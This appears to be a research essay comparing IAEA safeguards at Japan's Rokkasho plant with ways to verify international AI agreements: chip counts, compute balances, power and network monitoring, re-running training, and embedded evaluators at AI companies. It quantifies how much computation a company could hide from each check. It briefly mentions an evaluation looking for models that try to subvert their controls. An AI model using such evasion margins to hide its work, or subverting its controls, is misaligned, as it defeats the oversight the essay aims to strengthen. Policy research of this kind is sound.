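Research on verification has widened to cover more possible rules. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrated on unauthorised development and left unauthorised use to later work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work, sorts these agreements into five families.

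The most detailed study of instruments is a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Under its framework, adapted from one used by the IAEA, inspectors have to check both that the declared work is what the company says it is and that there is no undeclared work. The IAEA has the same two tasks at Rokkasho, where accurate accounts of the declared fuel would not reveal undeclared fuel.

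### Counting the chips

Chips are the easiest part to verify because they are separate, numbered objects, like the fuel assemblies in Rokkasho's ponds. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. One equivalent is a hardware inventory report, in which a company would list the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data center, much as a nuclear operator lists its material. Counting the equipment would be fairly simple, but Krawec rates the report's feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand one.

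Inspectors could check the list by opening a random selection of racks, then use seals and cameras to preserve continuity of knowledge between visits. They could check a much smaller share than in Rokkasho's powder store, where they would have to measure nearly every canister to be confident of finding a single empty one, because a single missing chip hardly matters. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 40% of that speed, would take almost 800 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. A company would need about 9,600 such chips to do that much in 30 days. If that many were missing from a center with 100,000 chips, inspectors who checked 30 places at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the gaps.

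Extra chips are harder to find, because a random check of the list cannot reveal chips that are not on it. Inspectors would have to search the building. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing design information verification from the IAEA to check that a data center has no hidden rooms. To detect data centers hidden elsewhere, they propose tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, although chips already sold would be difficult to trace.

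Nobody seems to have published a trial of such an inventory at a large data center. Even a perfect inventory would show only what the chips could do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats locating chips as a separate goal from ruling out a large training run on known chips.

### A monthly balance of computation

Suppose inspectors monitor a hyperscale AI data center, a site with tens of thousands of chips or more. This one has 100,000, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The chips achieve 40% of that speed on average, which is their utilisation. The total computation is:

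C = N · F · u · t

Here N is the number of chips, F is the peak speed, u is the utilisation and t is the time in seconds. In 30 days the center performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000, or about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate, it performs enough computation to pass the EU's threshold every three days.

Inspectors would compare this total with the work the company had declared. If their measurement had a constant error of 1%, the company could hide about 10²⁴ FLOP a month, and the hidden total would pass 10²⁵ in under ten months. Closing the balance every week would not help, because the error would be the same each week, as with a wrongly calibrated tank at Rokkasho.

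The AI accounts could be less accurate than the plutonium accounts and still be good enough. Over a year, 10²⁵ FLOP is about 0.8% of the center's computation, while 8 kg is only 0.1% of Rokkasho's plutonium. With the usual 5% false alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, inspectors would need a standard deviation of at most 0.24% for the computation, compared with 0.03% for the plutonium. A center with 800,000 chips would not have this advantage.

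Nobody can yet measure a data center's computation to within 1%, let alone 0.24%. Utilization is the hardest part to measure. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. For training, companies commonly achieve around 50%.

One of their proposed methods avoids measuring the chips' speed. Inspectors count the hours for which the chips were active and assume that the company used them efficiently:

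Chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour · assumed utilisation)

In 30 days the example center has 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors assume 50% utilisation, the declared 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 57.6 million of them. At the same utilisation, the chips could do another 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the remaining 14.4 million hours. An honest company that ran at 40% would therefore appear to have hidden more than two and a half times the EU's threshold in a month. If inspectors lowered their assumption to 40% to avoid this false alarm, a company that secretly achieved 50% could hide that much extra computation.

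Smaller effects matter too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, as much as the whole error in the example. Training programs sometimes calculate the same intermediate result twice because that is quicker than fetching it from memory. The usual formulas for a model's training computation count this work only once, so an agreement would have to state whether it included the repeated calculations.

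### What a power meter can show

A power meter is the nearest thing in a data center to a gauge on a tank. It runs continuously and can sit outside the company's own chips and software. Kimpson and colleagues describe the relation between power and computation as:

P = r · F + P₀

Here P is the power, r is the energy used per operation, F is now the number of operations actually performed per second, and P₀ is the power that the equipment draws for other purposes. An inspector who knew r and P₀ could calculate F. But r depends on the format and values of the numbers and on the chip's settings, all of which the company controls.

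Kimpson and colleagues measured how much r varies on Nvidia's A100 chip. For one common number format, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If a company declares 10¹⁸ operations, they could therefore take anywhere from 1.1 to 2.2 megajoules. A company that needed only 1.1 megajoules for them could use another 1.1 on hidden work, and the total would still be consistent with its declaration. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the lowest figure in the experiments, that would be enough for about 2 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations, twice the declared number.

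Hidden work also needs time on the chip, which lowers the limit. Kimpson and colleagues combined both constraints and calculated how much a company could hide in the worst case, as a percentage of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. The percentage falls as inspectors learn or assume more:

| What inspectors know or assume | Most work that could be hidden |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
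| Also its energy cost, from re-running it under known chip settings | 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs as much energy as a language-model task they measured | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was in use throughout, so never cold | 5.9% |

The first figure exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster format than the declared work. It is an upper bound that a real company might not reach, since every condition would have to favor the company at once. In a test on actual chips, the researchers hid 41% without exceeding the energy limit.

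Reaching the 34% limit requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of finding it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, re-running the declared work leaves the limit near 100%. Even if the 5.9% limit applied to the whole example center, the company could still hide 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month. That is only a rough comparison, because the researchers measured single A100s and have not worked out a limit for a facility with many chips.

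Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work is going on. In training, many chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that inference lacks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. On simulated data, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. This required at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

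A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a compliant center. The researchers therefore also combined the results over a whole day. They tested eight general ways of disguising training. The most effective one hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. In small experiments, training a model to the same standard took 93% to 267% more computation with this kind of disguise.

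These results would be very encouraging if they held in a real data center, but the power data came from a model. Kimpson and colleagues adapted the training part of the model from earlier work by Ko and Zhu, who could not test it against measurements from large facilities because those are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measured power. They also point out that some inference is periodic and might set off the alarm, and that batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. In that case, inspectors could put another meter on the chips' side of the batteries.

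Tests on real hardware have so far used single chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes 930 five-second recordings of an Nvidia H200's power draw, sampled ten million times a second. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. At that error rate, a single round of checks on 100,000 chips would mislabel 3,000. A probe of this kind also has to sit very close to the chip. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters might cover a whole center, but measuring each chip precisely could mean altering the servers.

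Another approach is to check whether a chip is doing the work the company declared, much as software at Rokkasho compares each tank's behaviour with an expected pattern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that this worked on one H200 when the reference patterns covered every declared kind of work. If a pattern was missing, declared work could raise a false alarm, or the gap could hide a real departure from the declaration. Inspectors would therefore have to update the patterns whenever the company introduced a new kind of work, which AI companies presumably do far more often than JNFL changes its process.

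### Watching the network

Data enter and leave a data center through a limited number of cables. A network tap copies or records the traffic on such a cable. It is like the detectors at Rokkasho in the two canals that every fuel assembly has to pass through, and both methods require that there be no other way in or out.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap that would fingerprint the data on every link into or out of the cluster. A digital fingerprint is a short number calculated from a much larger piece of data, and almost any change to the data changes the fingerprint. Inspectors could keep the fingerprints instead of the data itself, which can reach about a petabyte a day on a typical link of 100 gigabits a second. They could later check whether the data the company gives them match what passed through the cable. Other parts of the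 system would have to re-run the work and search for secret transmitters.

A tap at the edge is most useful for inference, because questions must come in and answers must go out. Training needs much less outside traffic, because once the training data are inside, the chips could work for weeks and exchange results only with each other. Inspectors would need taps inside the center to see those exchanges, and encrypted traffic would reveal little unless the company shared the key. Baker and colleagues say the strongest version of these taps would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. They list both the devices and the methods for analysing the recordings as unsolved problems, so internal taps are further from use than power meters.

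### Logs signed by the chips

The chips are the best source of data on their own activity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would issue digitally signed certificates recording, for example, how many hours they had been active or how much computation a training run had used. If the certificates were genuine and complete, inspectors could add up the recorded figures instead of guessing the utilisation.

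At Rokkasho, the closest counterpart to a chip's signed certificate is the signal that inspectors copy from JNFL's own tank sensors. Inspectors could not tell from the signature whether the chip had counted correctly. They would also need to know that the company had not deleted a certificate or prevented the chip from making one. Baker and colleagues outline a way to establish this by controlling which software a chip can start. They report that developers have already released a limited version of signed certificates, but it does not guarantee that none are missing.

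They doubt that present chips are secure enough. Their evidence includes an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and its competitor AMD. A hardware flaw might force the owner to replace the chip. Replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Ordinary chips already report their power, memory use and activity to the company's software. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Kimpson and colleagues tested whether such readings could reveal training. They used 93 training tasks (59 of them disguised), 40 inference tasks and 19 tasks unrelated to AI. They report that the method identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but that this fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised tasks. They also assumed that the readings were genuine, whereas in an inspection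 the readings would come from hardware that the company controls.

### Re-running part of the work

None of these signals proves that a particular calculation produced a particular model. To check that, inspectors can repeat part of the training. A company regularly saves the model's weights during training, which divides the run into segments. Inspectors choose a segment, load the weights saved at its start, run the declared program on the declared data, and see whether they get the weights saved at its end.

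They would do this on a trusted cluster, a smaller group of chips that both sides had secured. The cluster would have much the same role as the On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho, but the sampling works differently. A vial represents the whole tank if JNFL has mixed the contents. A training run has no equivalent of mixing, so one correct segment doesn't show that the next is correct, and inspectors have to check many segments, chosen at random.

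If the company has misdeclared a fraction p of the segments and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are misdeclared, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the example center spends the whole month on one run, divided into 30,000 segments of about 86 seconds, checking 300 of them means repeating 1% of the work. That would occupy 1,000 equally fast chips for a month. With shorter segments, the same 300 checks would take less computation.

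The misdeclared 1% is about 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as a 1% measurement error could hide in the computation balance. Re-running a sample of the declared work is a good way to detect false declarations of this size, but it cannot find work that the company never declared.

The calculation also assumes that the company hands over its records before it learns which segments inspectors will check, and that inspectors recognise every false segment they check. If they recognised only half, the chance of detection would fall from 95% to 78%. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might construct records that pass a simple re-run without having done the declared work, so they want further tests of the data and programs.

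Honest work can also fail the test, because computers round numbers after each step and the order of the steps can change the answer. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same model can give different results on different chips, or on the same chip if it schedules the steps differently, and that small differences can grow over a training run. If 1% of honest segments failed to match, 300 checks would produce three false alarms on average.

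*Hawkeye* addresses this by reproducing an Nvidia chip's multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Inspectors could then check a result without trusting the same kind of chip. They could probably check only very small pieces of a computation, because imitating an AI chip on other hardware takes about 10,000 times as much work, as estimated by an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed.

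For inference, inspectors can instead check whether a difference is too large for rounding errors to explain. *DiFR* (2025) compares a model's output with that of a trusted copy that uses the same random numbers. Within 300 tokens (words or parts of words), the test almost perfectly distinguished a correctly run model from one whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies re-running to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and studies whether sealed records of how much the model changed in each interval can reduce the computing the audit needs. However, fine-tuning is usually a far smaller job than training a frontier model on 100,000 chips.

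A company could also supply a mathematical proof that it did the work correctly, which inspectors could check without repeating the work. Producing such a proof is still extremely slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that one inference by a model with 70 billion weights took about 13.9 hours, almost all of it spent recording the calculation in a form suitable for proof. Checking the proof took 46 seconds. The proof covered five of the 163 parts of the calculation, so if one part had been false, the proof would have had only a 3% chance of including it.

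Re-running declared work is still the best-tested way to verify it. The company would have to save far more data than it might otherwise keep, and let inspectors use its weights and programs under some form of protection.

### What computation leaves behind

The comparison with Rokkasho works best for monitoring the flow of computation through a data center. In both places, so much passes through that a small percentage error can add up to a forbidden quantity, so inspectors have to compare different kinds of evidence. Suppose a company declares a day of inference, but the power rises and falls once a second and few answers leave through the network. The company would have to explain the discrepancy. To hide training, it would have to make the power, traffic and logs agree, much as someone who falsified one tank reading at Rokkasho would have to alter the next tank's too. This works only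 if the sources of evidence are independent. A signed log and a chip's own power reading are not, because one flaw in the chip could falsify both.

The comparison fails when inspectors need to recheck an earlier measurement. Plutonium that has not left a plant is still there to be found. PNC eventually accounted for most of the powder missing at its MOX plant in Tokai by taking the equipment apart and recovering the powder. Computation leaves only heat, which dissipates. The balance for a data center therefore has no opening or closing inventory, and inspectors cannot use this month's measurement to correct last month's. If all the meters failed for three days, the example center could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, and no later inspection of the chips would reveal it. Gaps in the record could therefore be more serious than at Rokkasho, where inspectors can often measure a canister again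 after a camera fails.

Training produces a model, but copying the model leaves the original in place, so nobody would notice anything missing. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a small portable drive. Its size would not show how much computation went into training it.

Power readings are also more ambiguous than tank readings. If a tank reading leaves doubt about what the liquid is, the IAEA can settle the question with a laboratory sample. Data center inspectors with an ambiguous power record have no sample to take and can only re-run what the company says it did, so they depend more on the company's declaration than the IAEA does.

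The amount that inspectors need to detect may also change. The IAEA still uses 8 kg of plutonium, but Baker and colleagues note that developers need less and less computation to reach a given level of AI capability. In the example center, a constant 1% error hides about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. If the computation needed for a dangerous model halved every year, inspectors would have to halve their error every year to keep the same protection.

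## Building and sharing monitoring equipment in AI data centers

Most of the instruments proposed for AI data centers exist only as designs or small experiments, so nobody has yet had to decide where in the building they would go, who would own them, or who would see the results first. At Rokkasho, the parties settled several of these questions late, which caused problems. An AI agreement could settle them earlier, but its inspectors would have much less time than Rokkasho's did.

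### Requirements before construction

The IAEA began work on Rokkasho in 1987 and first applied safeguards to the reprocessing plant 19 years later, in 2006. AI companies build large data centers in a few years or less. If a company took two years to build each center and replaced the chips every four years, it could build nine centers one after another in those 19 years, and the first would be on its fifth set of chips.

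The nuclear industry moves more slowly than the AI industry, so data center inspectors could not count on having as much time to prepare as nuclear inspectors do. In *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"*, Findlay (2025) notes that Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor took 18 years and a project in the United Arab Emirates took 16. He concludes that the IAEA should have enough time to prepare for the reactors now under construction.

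They could still ask for a few general provisions before they knew exactly which instruments they wanted. These might include a lockable room, spare cable ducts, space for a second meter on each power feed, and as few cable entrances as possible. All of this costs little while the building is still being designed. By the time the IAEA could say what it needed at Rokkasho, JNFL's contracts had made changes difficult. The provisions may still turn out to be the wrong ones, since a spare duct is little help if the agreement later requires a probe beside every chip.

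Adding equipment late would at least be easier than at Rokkasho, because people can walk into a data center and work on it. The main cost is lost computing time. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, so if they last four years, every idle day wastes about $2 million. A week's shutdown to install network taps would waste about $14 million. Working on one hall at a time would spread the loss without reducing it, if each hall still had to stop for a week. A better time to install the equipment would be when the owner replaces the chips, because the racks are open then anyway.

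The size of future sites also affects the choice of equipment. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) projected from past trends that a training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, though this may prove wrong. A site with 10 million chips would need 100 times as many chip probes as one with 100,000. Inspectors making random checks would have to check about 3,100 places at the larger site, instead of 30 at the smaller one, to have a 95% chance of noticing that 9,600 chips were missing. The number of meters on the main power feed would not grow in this way, although the same percentage error would hide more computation at the larger site.

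All this favors modular equipment. Seals, cameras, power meters and the inspectors' computers could stay in place when the owner changes the chips. Anything that depends on a particular chip should be in a part that technicians can swap. Findlay points out that a few companies build most large reactors to a small number of designs, so the IAEA does not have to invent new safeguards for each one. Inspectors could likewise approve a monitoring kit once for a standard data hall and reuse it. But a flaw in the kit would then affect every site that used it.

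A pilot site would show whether the monitoring equipment works. The IAEA is looking for pilot facilities to test safeguards for new reactor types, but according to Findlay, some states have had trouble naming a supplier as a model case. For AI, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests starting with export controls, because American officials already have a reason to check where exported chips are. The same methods could later serve an international agreement. The paper rates site visits as an established and highly effective but invasive way to check a chip's location. It rates remote video inspections lower, but they are less invasive.

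Export checks would test methods for counting chips but would teach inspectors little about measuring what the chips do. To learn that, they would need a company or government to let them run a trial in one of its working data halls. The trial would also have to be short. If the parties took six months to agree on it, a year to run it and six months to study the results, the process would take up half of a four-year chip generation.

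### A forum that includes rivals

The LASCAR forum brought governments, operators and inspectors together for four years, but set no figure for the smallest loss that the whole system should detect. A forum on data centers could have a deadline of perhaps a year and be required to propose such a figure. It would need to include chip manufacturers as well as AI companies, because some of the proposed instruments depend on changes to the hardware.

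The AI industry is small enough to make shared monitoring equipment practical. Belfield expects that governments could focus on five to ten companies. He writes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three firms, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. He would build on the international AI summits and the network of government AI safety institutes, and add a permanent secretariat to continue the work between summits. Krawec suggests a research initiative on verification within an existing body such as the OECD, partly to get the United States and China to work together.

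The comparison with LASCAR is weakest on that last aim, because LASCAR's five governments were allies. An AI forum without China would leave out one of the countries whose compliance matters most, but an American company might refuse to explain its network to a forum that included Chinese engineers. The members could begin with equipment that reveals little, such as seals and meters for the main power supply, and test it on older chips. That might allow them to start, though they would learn less about the newest centers.

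### Inspecting the cables before a hall opens

IAEA inspectors had to trace Rokkasho's pipes before JNFL closed the cells, because nobody could go back in. Inspectors could still enter a data hall after it opens, but inspecting it beforehand is more convenient because the racks are empty, the cables are easier to follow, and no secret model is running. They could compare the building with its drawings, look for undeclared rooms, and record every place where power or data enters.

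The internal network may matter just as much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes limits on how quickly chips can exchange data as one way to allow inference while preventing large-scale training. If the rules allowed fast connections only within groups of 1,000 chips, inspectors at a center with 100,000 chips could concentrate on the cables leaving each of the 100 groups and ignore the far more numerous cables inside them.

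The results of a data center inspection go out of date quickly. Adding a pipe to a closed cell at Rokkasho would be a major engineering job, while a technician can plug in a network cable in a minute. Software can also change some connections without anyone touching a cable. The first inspection therefore provides only a baseline. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident cameras to watch both the chips and the verification equipment. Inspectors could also seal unused sockets and return unannounced to compare the cables with their earlier record.

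Companies will object that the network layout is a trade secret. The IAEA faced the same objection about sensitive drawings, and its former project staff recommended leaving such drawings at the plant under two seals. Findlay writes that the agency protects commercially sensitive reactor designs as strictly as the other design information that states must give it in confidence.

### Who owns the instruments and who sees the data first

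After Rokkasho, Ehinger and Johnson recommended separate instruments wherever possible. This should be easier in a data center, which has no radioactive cells where only one detector will fit. Inspectors could own the power meters, the cameras and the taps on outside cables. They would still have to share anything built into the chips.

A foreign intelligence service, however, could use an inspector's device to get into an AI company's data center. Unlike a neutron counter, which cannot take the plutonium it measures, a device connected to the network might copy a model. The company would want to take the device apart before installing it, and the inspectors would then worry that the company had altered it.

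The parties could deal with this by choosing at random which devices to dismantle and which to install. Suppose the inspectors bring 20 identical devices, the company randomly picks 10 to dismantle, and the inspectors install the other 10 under seal. If the inspectors had hidden a transmitter in four of the 20, the company would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If they had altered only one, the chance would be 50%. Even so, a company guarding its most valuable model might still insist that no outside device connect to the internal network.

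JNFL must declare its figures before it sees the inspectors' data, but only part of this rule would work for AI data centers. An AI company needs immediate power readings to run the building, so it already knows much of what a meter will show. The inspectors could still withhold readings from their own instruments, their analysis and their choice of what to check until the company has declared its figures. The host government should have to wait until then too, especially if it uses the data center itself.

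AI work also changes too quickly for a detailed schedule. A company might stop a failed experiment after ten minutes and give the chips to another team. It could keep a log instead of declaring its plans, and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the log every hour. The company then couldn't rewrite the log later undetected. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the log's contents if the company added some random data to prevent guessing.

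At the end of a 30-day month, the inspectors would hold 720 hourly fingerprints and could ask to see 60 of the hours. If the company had falsified 36 hours, they would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. They would still need the power readings and re-run calculations to recognise the false entry.

### A shared room for weights and code

Rokkasho's chemists analyse samples inside the plant so that the material does not have to leave. A data center could have a similar facility for information. The company would bring in the weights, programs and logs the inspectors chose. The inspectors would examine them on computers that both sides had checked and that had no outside connection. The company would then review the findings before they left the room, and the two sides would erase or seal the storage.

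A strict limit on how much information inspectors can send out would protect the model's weights well. At one 3,000-character report a day, smuggling out a 140-gigabyte model would take more than 100,000 years. But the limit would not protect ideas, because one sentence can describe a better way to train a model, and an inspector can remember it.

A METR study has already provided a partial test of publishing findings without the evidence behind them. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic gave it internal data and interviews with researchers, and kept the right to remove non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed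 most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, and it would be even stronger if the inspectors came from a rival country.

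In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low. But it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. So a confidential review can produce criticism despite redactions. A rival government might still not believe a favorable result, particularly since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, an uncertainty that a simple yes or no would have hidden.

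A two-seal store like the one at Rokkasho could be a partial remedy. The company and the inspectors could lock the redacted evidence in a room at the site, so that a second team could examine it if someone disputed the finding. This would stop either side from changing the evidence after the dispute began, but it would not satisfy a government that wanted to see the evidence for itself.

### What evaluators inside AI companies can do

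In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to use independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has so far gone further. On 15 October 2026, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public.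 Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own safety tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, disputes and publication, so OpenAI has faced some of the same questions as the designers of a shared facility.

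Critics say the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though it agreed not to hide data just because they were unfavorable. OpenAI replied that it expects the assessments to go deeper and that no standards for them exist yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, written on 28 November, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the groups good choices and thought the pilot might satisfy the White House Accord but did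 not meet Altman's earlier pledge.

Even with full employee access, these evaluators would have a different job from treaty inspectors:

| | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | IAEA inspectors at Rokkasho |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | The company's consent | Japan's treaty obligation |
| Who chooses them | The company | The IAEA |
| Main question | Are the models and safety practices adequate? | Is the plutonium accounted for, and does the plant run as declared? |
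| Main evidence | The company's models, records and staff | Instruments, samples and the operator's records |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that what assessors may see includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Assessors with this access would learn more about a particular model than an inspector with a power meter would. They would not learn from it what the other chips in the building were doing, or whether the company had another building.

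The financial arrangements also differ. JNFL pays for much of the equipment at Rokkasho but does not employ the IAEA's inspectors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for evaluations by the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems a sensible minimum for treaty inspectors too.

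UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank cannot tell its regulator to leave. The pilots are still useful preparation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes inspecting developers through interviews, audits of training records and possibly code reviews, and the evaluators are now learning how such work goes in practice. They also gained access within about two months of the September promises, much faster than any treaty could have provided it.

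### Whether the IAEA is a good model

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. Inspections of data centers would come last, after governments had gained experience with model testing and remote monitoring. He notes that the IAEA also started small, with its first safeguards covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

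Belfield answers three common criticisms. The first is that the main governments agreed on the scale and nature of the nuclear problem in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI today. He replies that they already see a possible threat to national security and that tests of new models will supply more evidence. The second is that software is intangible, to which he replies that training needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. The third is that the IAEA itself has failed, and in response he cites assessments that it has been remarkably successful.

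The second reply is the strongest, though it assumes that the most capable models will keep needing huge concentrations of chips. He acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case. The record on the third point is mixed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that IAEA inspectors then found violations. The agency was better at investigating a suspected site than at finding it. It also cannot punish violations and can only report them to its members and the UN Security Council.

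Belfield has a harder problem with speed, because he accepts that building these institutions may take years or decades. The draft treaty on superintelligence takes the drastic approach of requiring owners to switch off their chips if its technical body decides that inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are doing forbidden work. Inspectors must then verify that the chips stay off. The draft compares this to the rule that American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present.

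This would shift the usual time pressure from the inspectors to the company. At Rokkasho, the IAEA had to keep up with JNFL's construction schedule. Under the draft, a company without adequate monitoring would lose about $2 million a day on its 100,000 idle chips, so it would have a strong reason to help the inspectors finish. The potential losses would also make governments reluctant to sign, unless they were already very worried about AI.

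The other main doubt is whether inspectors would be given access to data centers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists data center inspections among the methods that need the host country's permission. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. The same concern could arise with data centers, since AI companies have at least as much proprietary information to protect.

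Rivals have accepted very intrusive inspections before. START I, which reduced American and Russian nuclear weapons, let each side station inspectors around the clock at some of the other's facilities. They checked every vehicle and container big enough to hold a restricted item. This is in some ways a better precedent for the United States and China than Rokkasho, because neither side trusted the other and both were under inspection. But the inspectors had an easier job, because a missile is much easier to detect than a copy of an AI model sent over a network cable.

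### What Japan had that an AI agreement may lack

Japan wanted the Rokkasho plant and wanted other countries to accept it, so it cooperated with the IAEA. It offered the agency money for a technical review before construction began, and JNFL adapted instruments and lent a specialist to the project in Vienna. A government that saw AI inspections mainly as a threat to its lead would have little reason to do the same.

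Japan also had a legal duty to accept inspection, which the United States and China, as nuclear-weapon states, do not have for their own nuclear plants. Findlay expects new reactors in such countries to add little to the IAEA's work, since the agency has less responsibility there. An AI agreement modeled on Rokkasho would therefore ask the two countries to accept an inspection duty that they have never had for nuclear energy.

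Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips depend on compliance. A country that refused inspections could not import the chips. This might persuade countries that rely on imports, but it gives no leverage over a country that controls the supply, and less and less over one that learns to make its own.

Money should be the easiest condition to reproduce. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. Even a small part of that would pay for a serious pilot. An international inspectorate would still need income that does not depend on companies' goodwill, perhaps from a fixed charge on every large data center.

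None of this would guarantee lasting access. Russia stopped inspections under New START, a later treaty in the same series, in August 2022. It suspended its participation six months later, giving Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. The equipment and procedures had not failed. If inspectors lost access to a data center in the same way, seals might show them on their return whether anyone had moved the chips, but the inspectors could not recover a record of what the chips had computed in the meantime.
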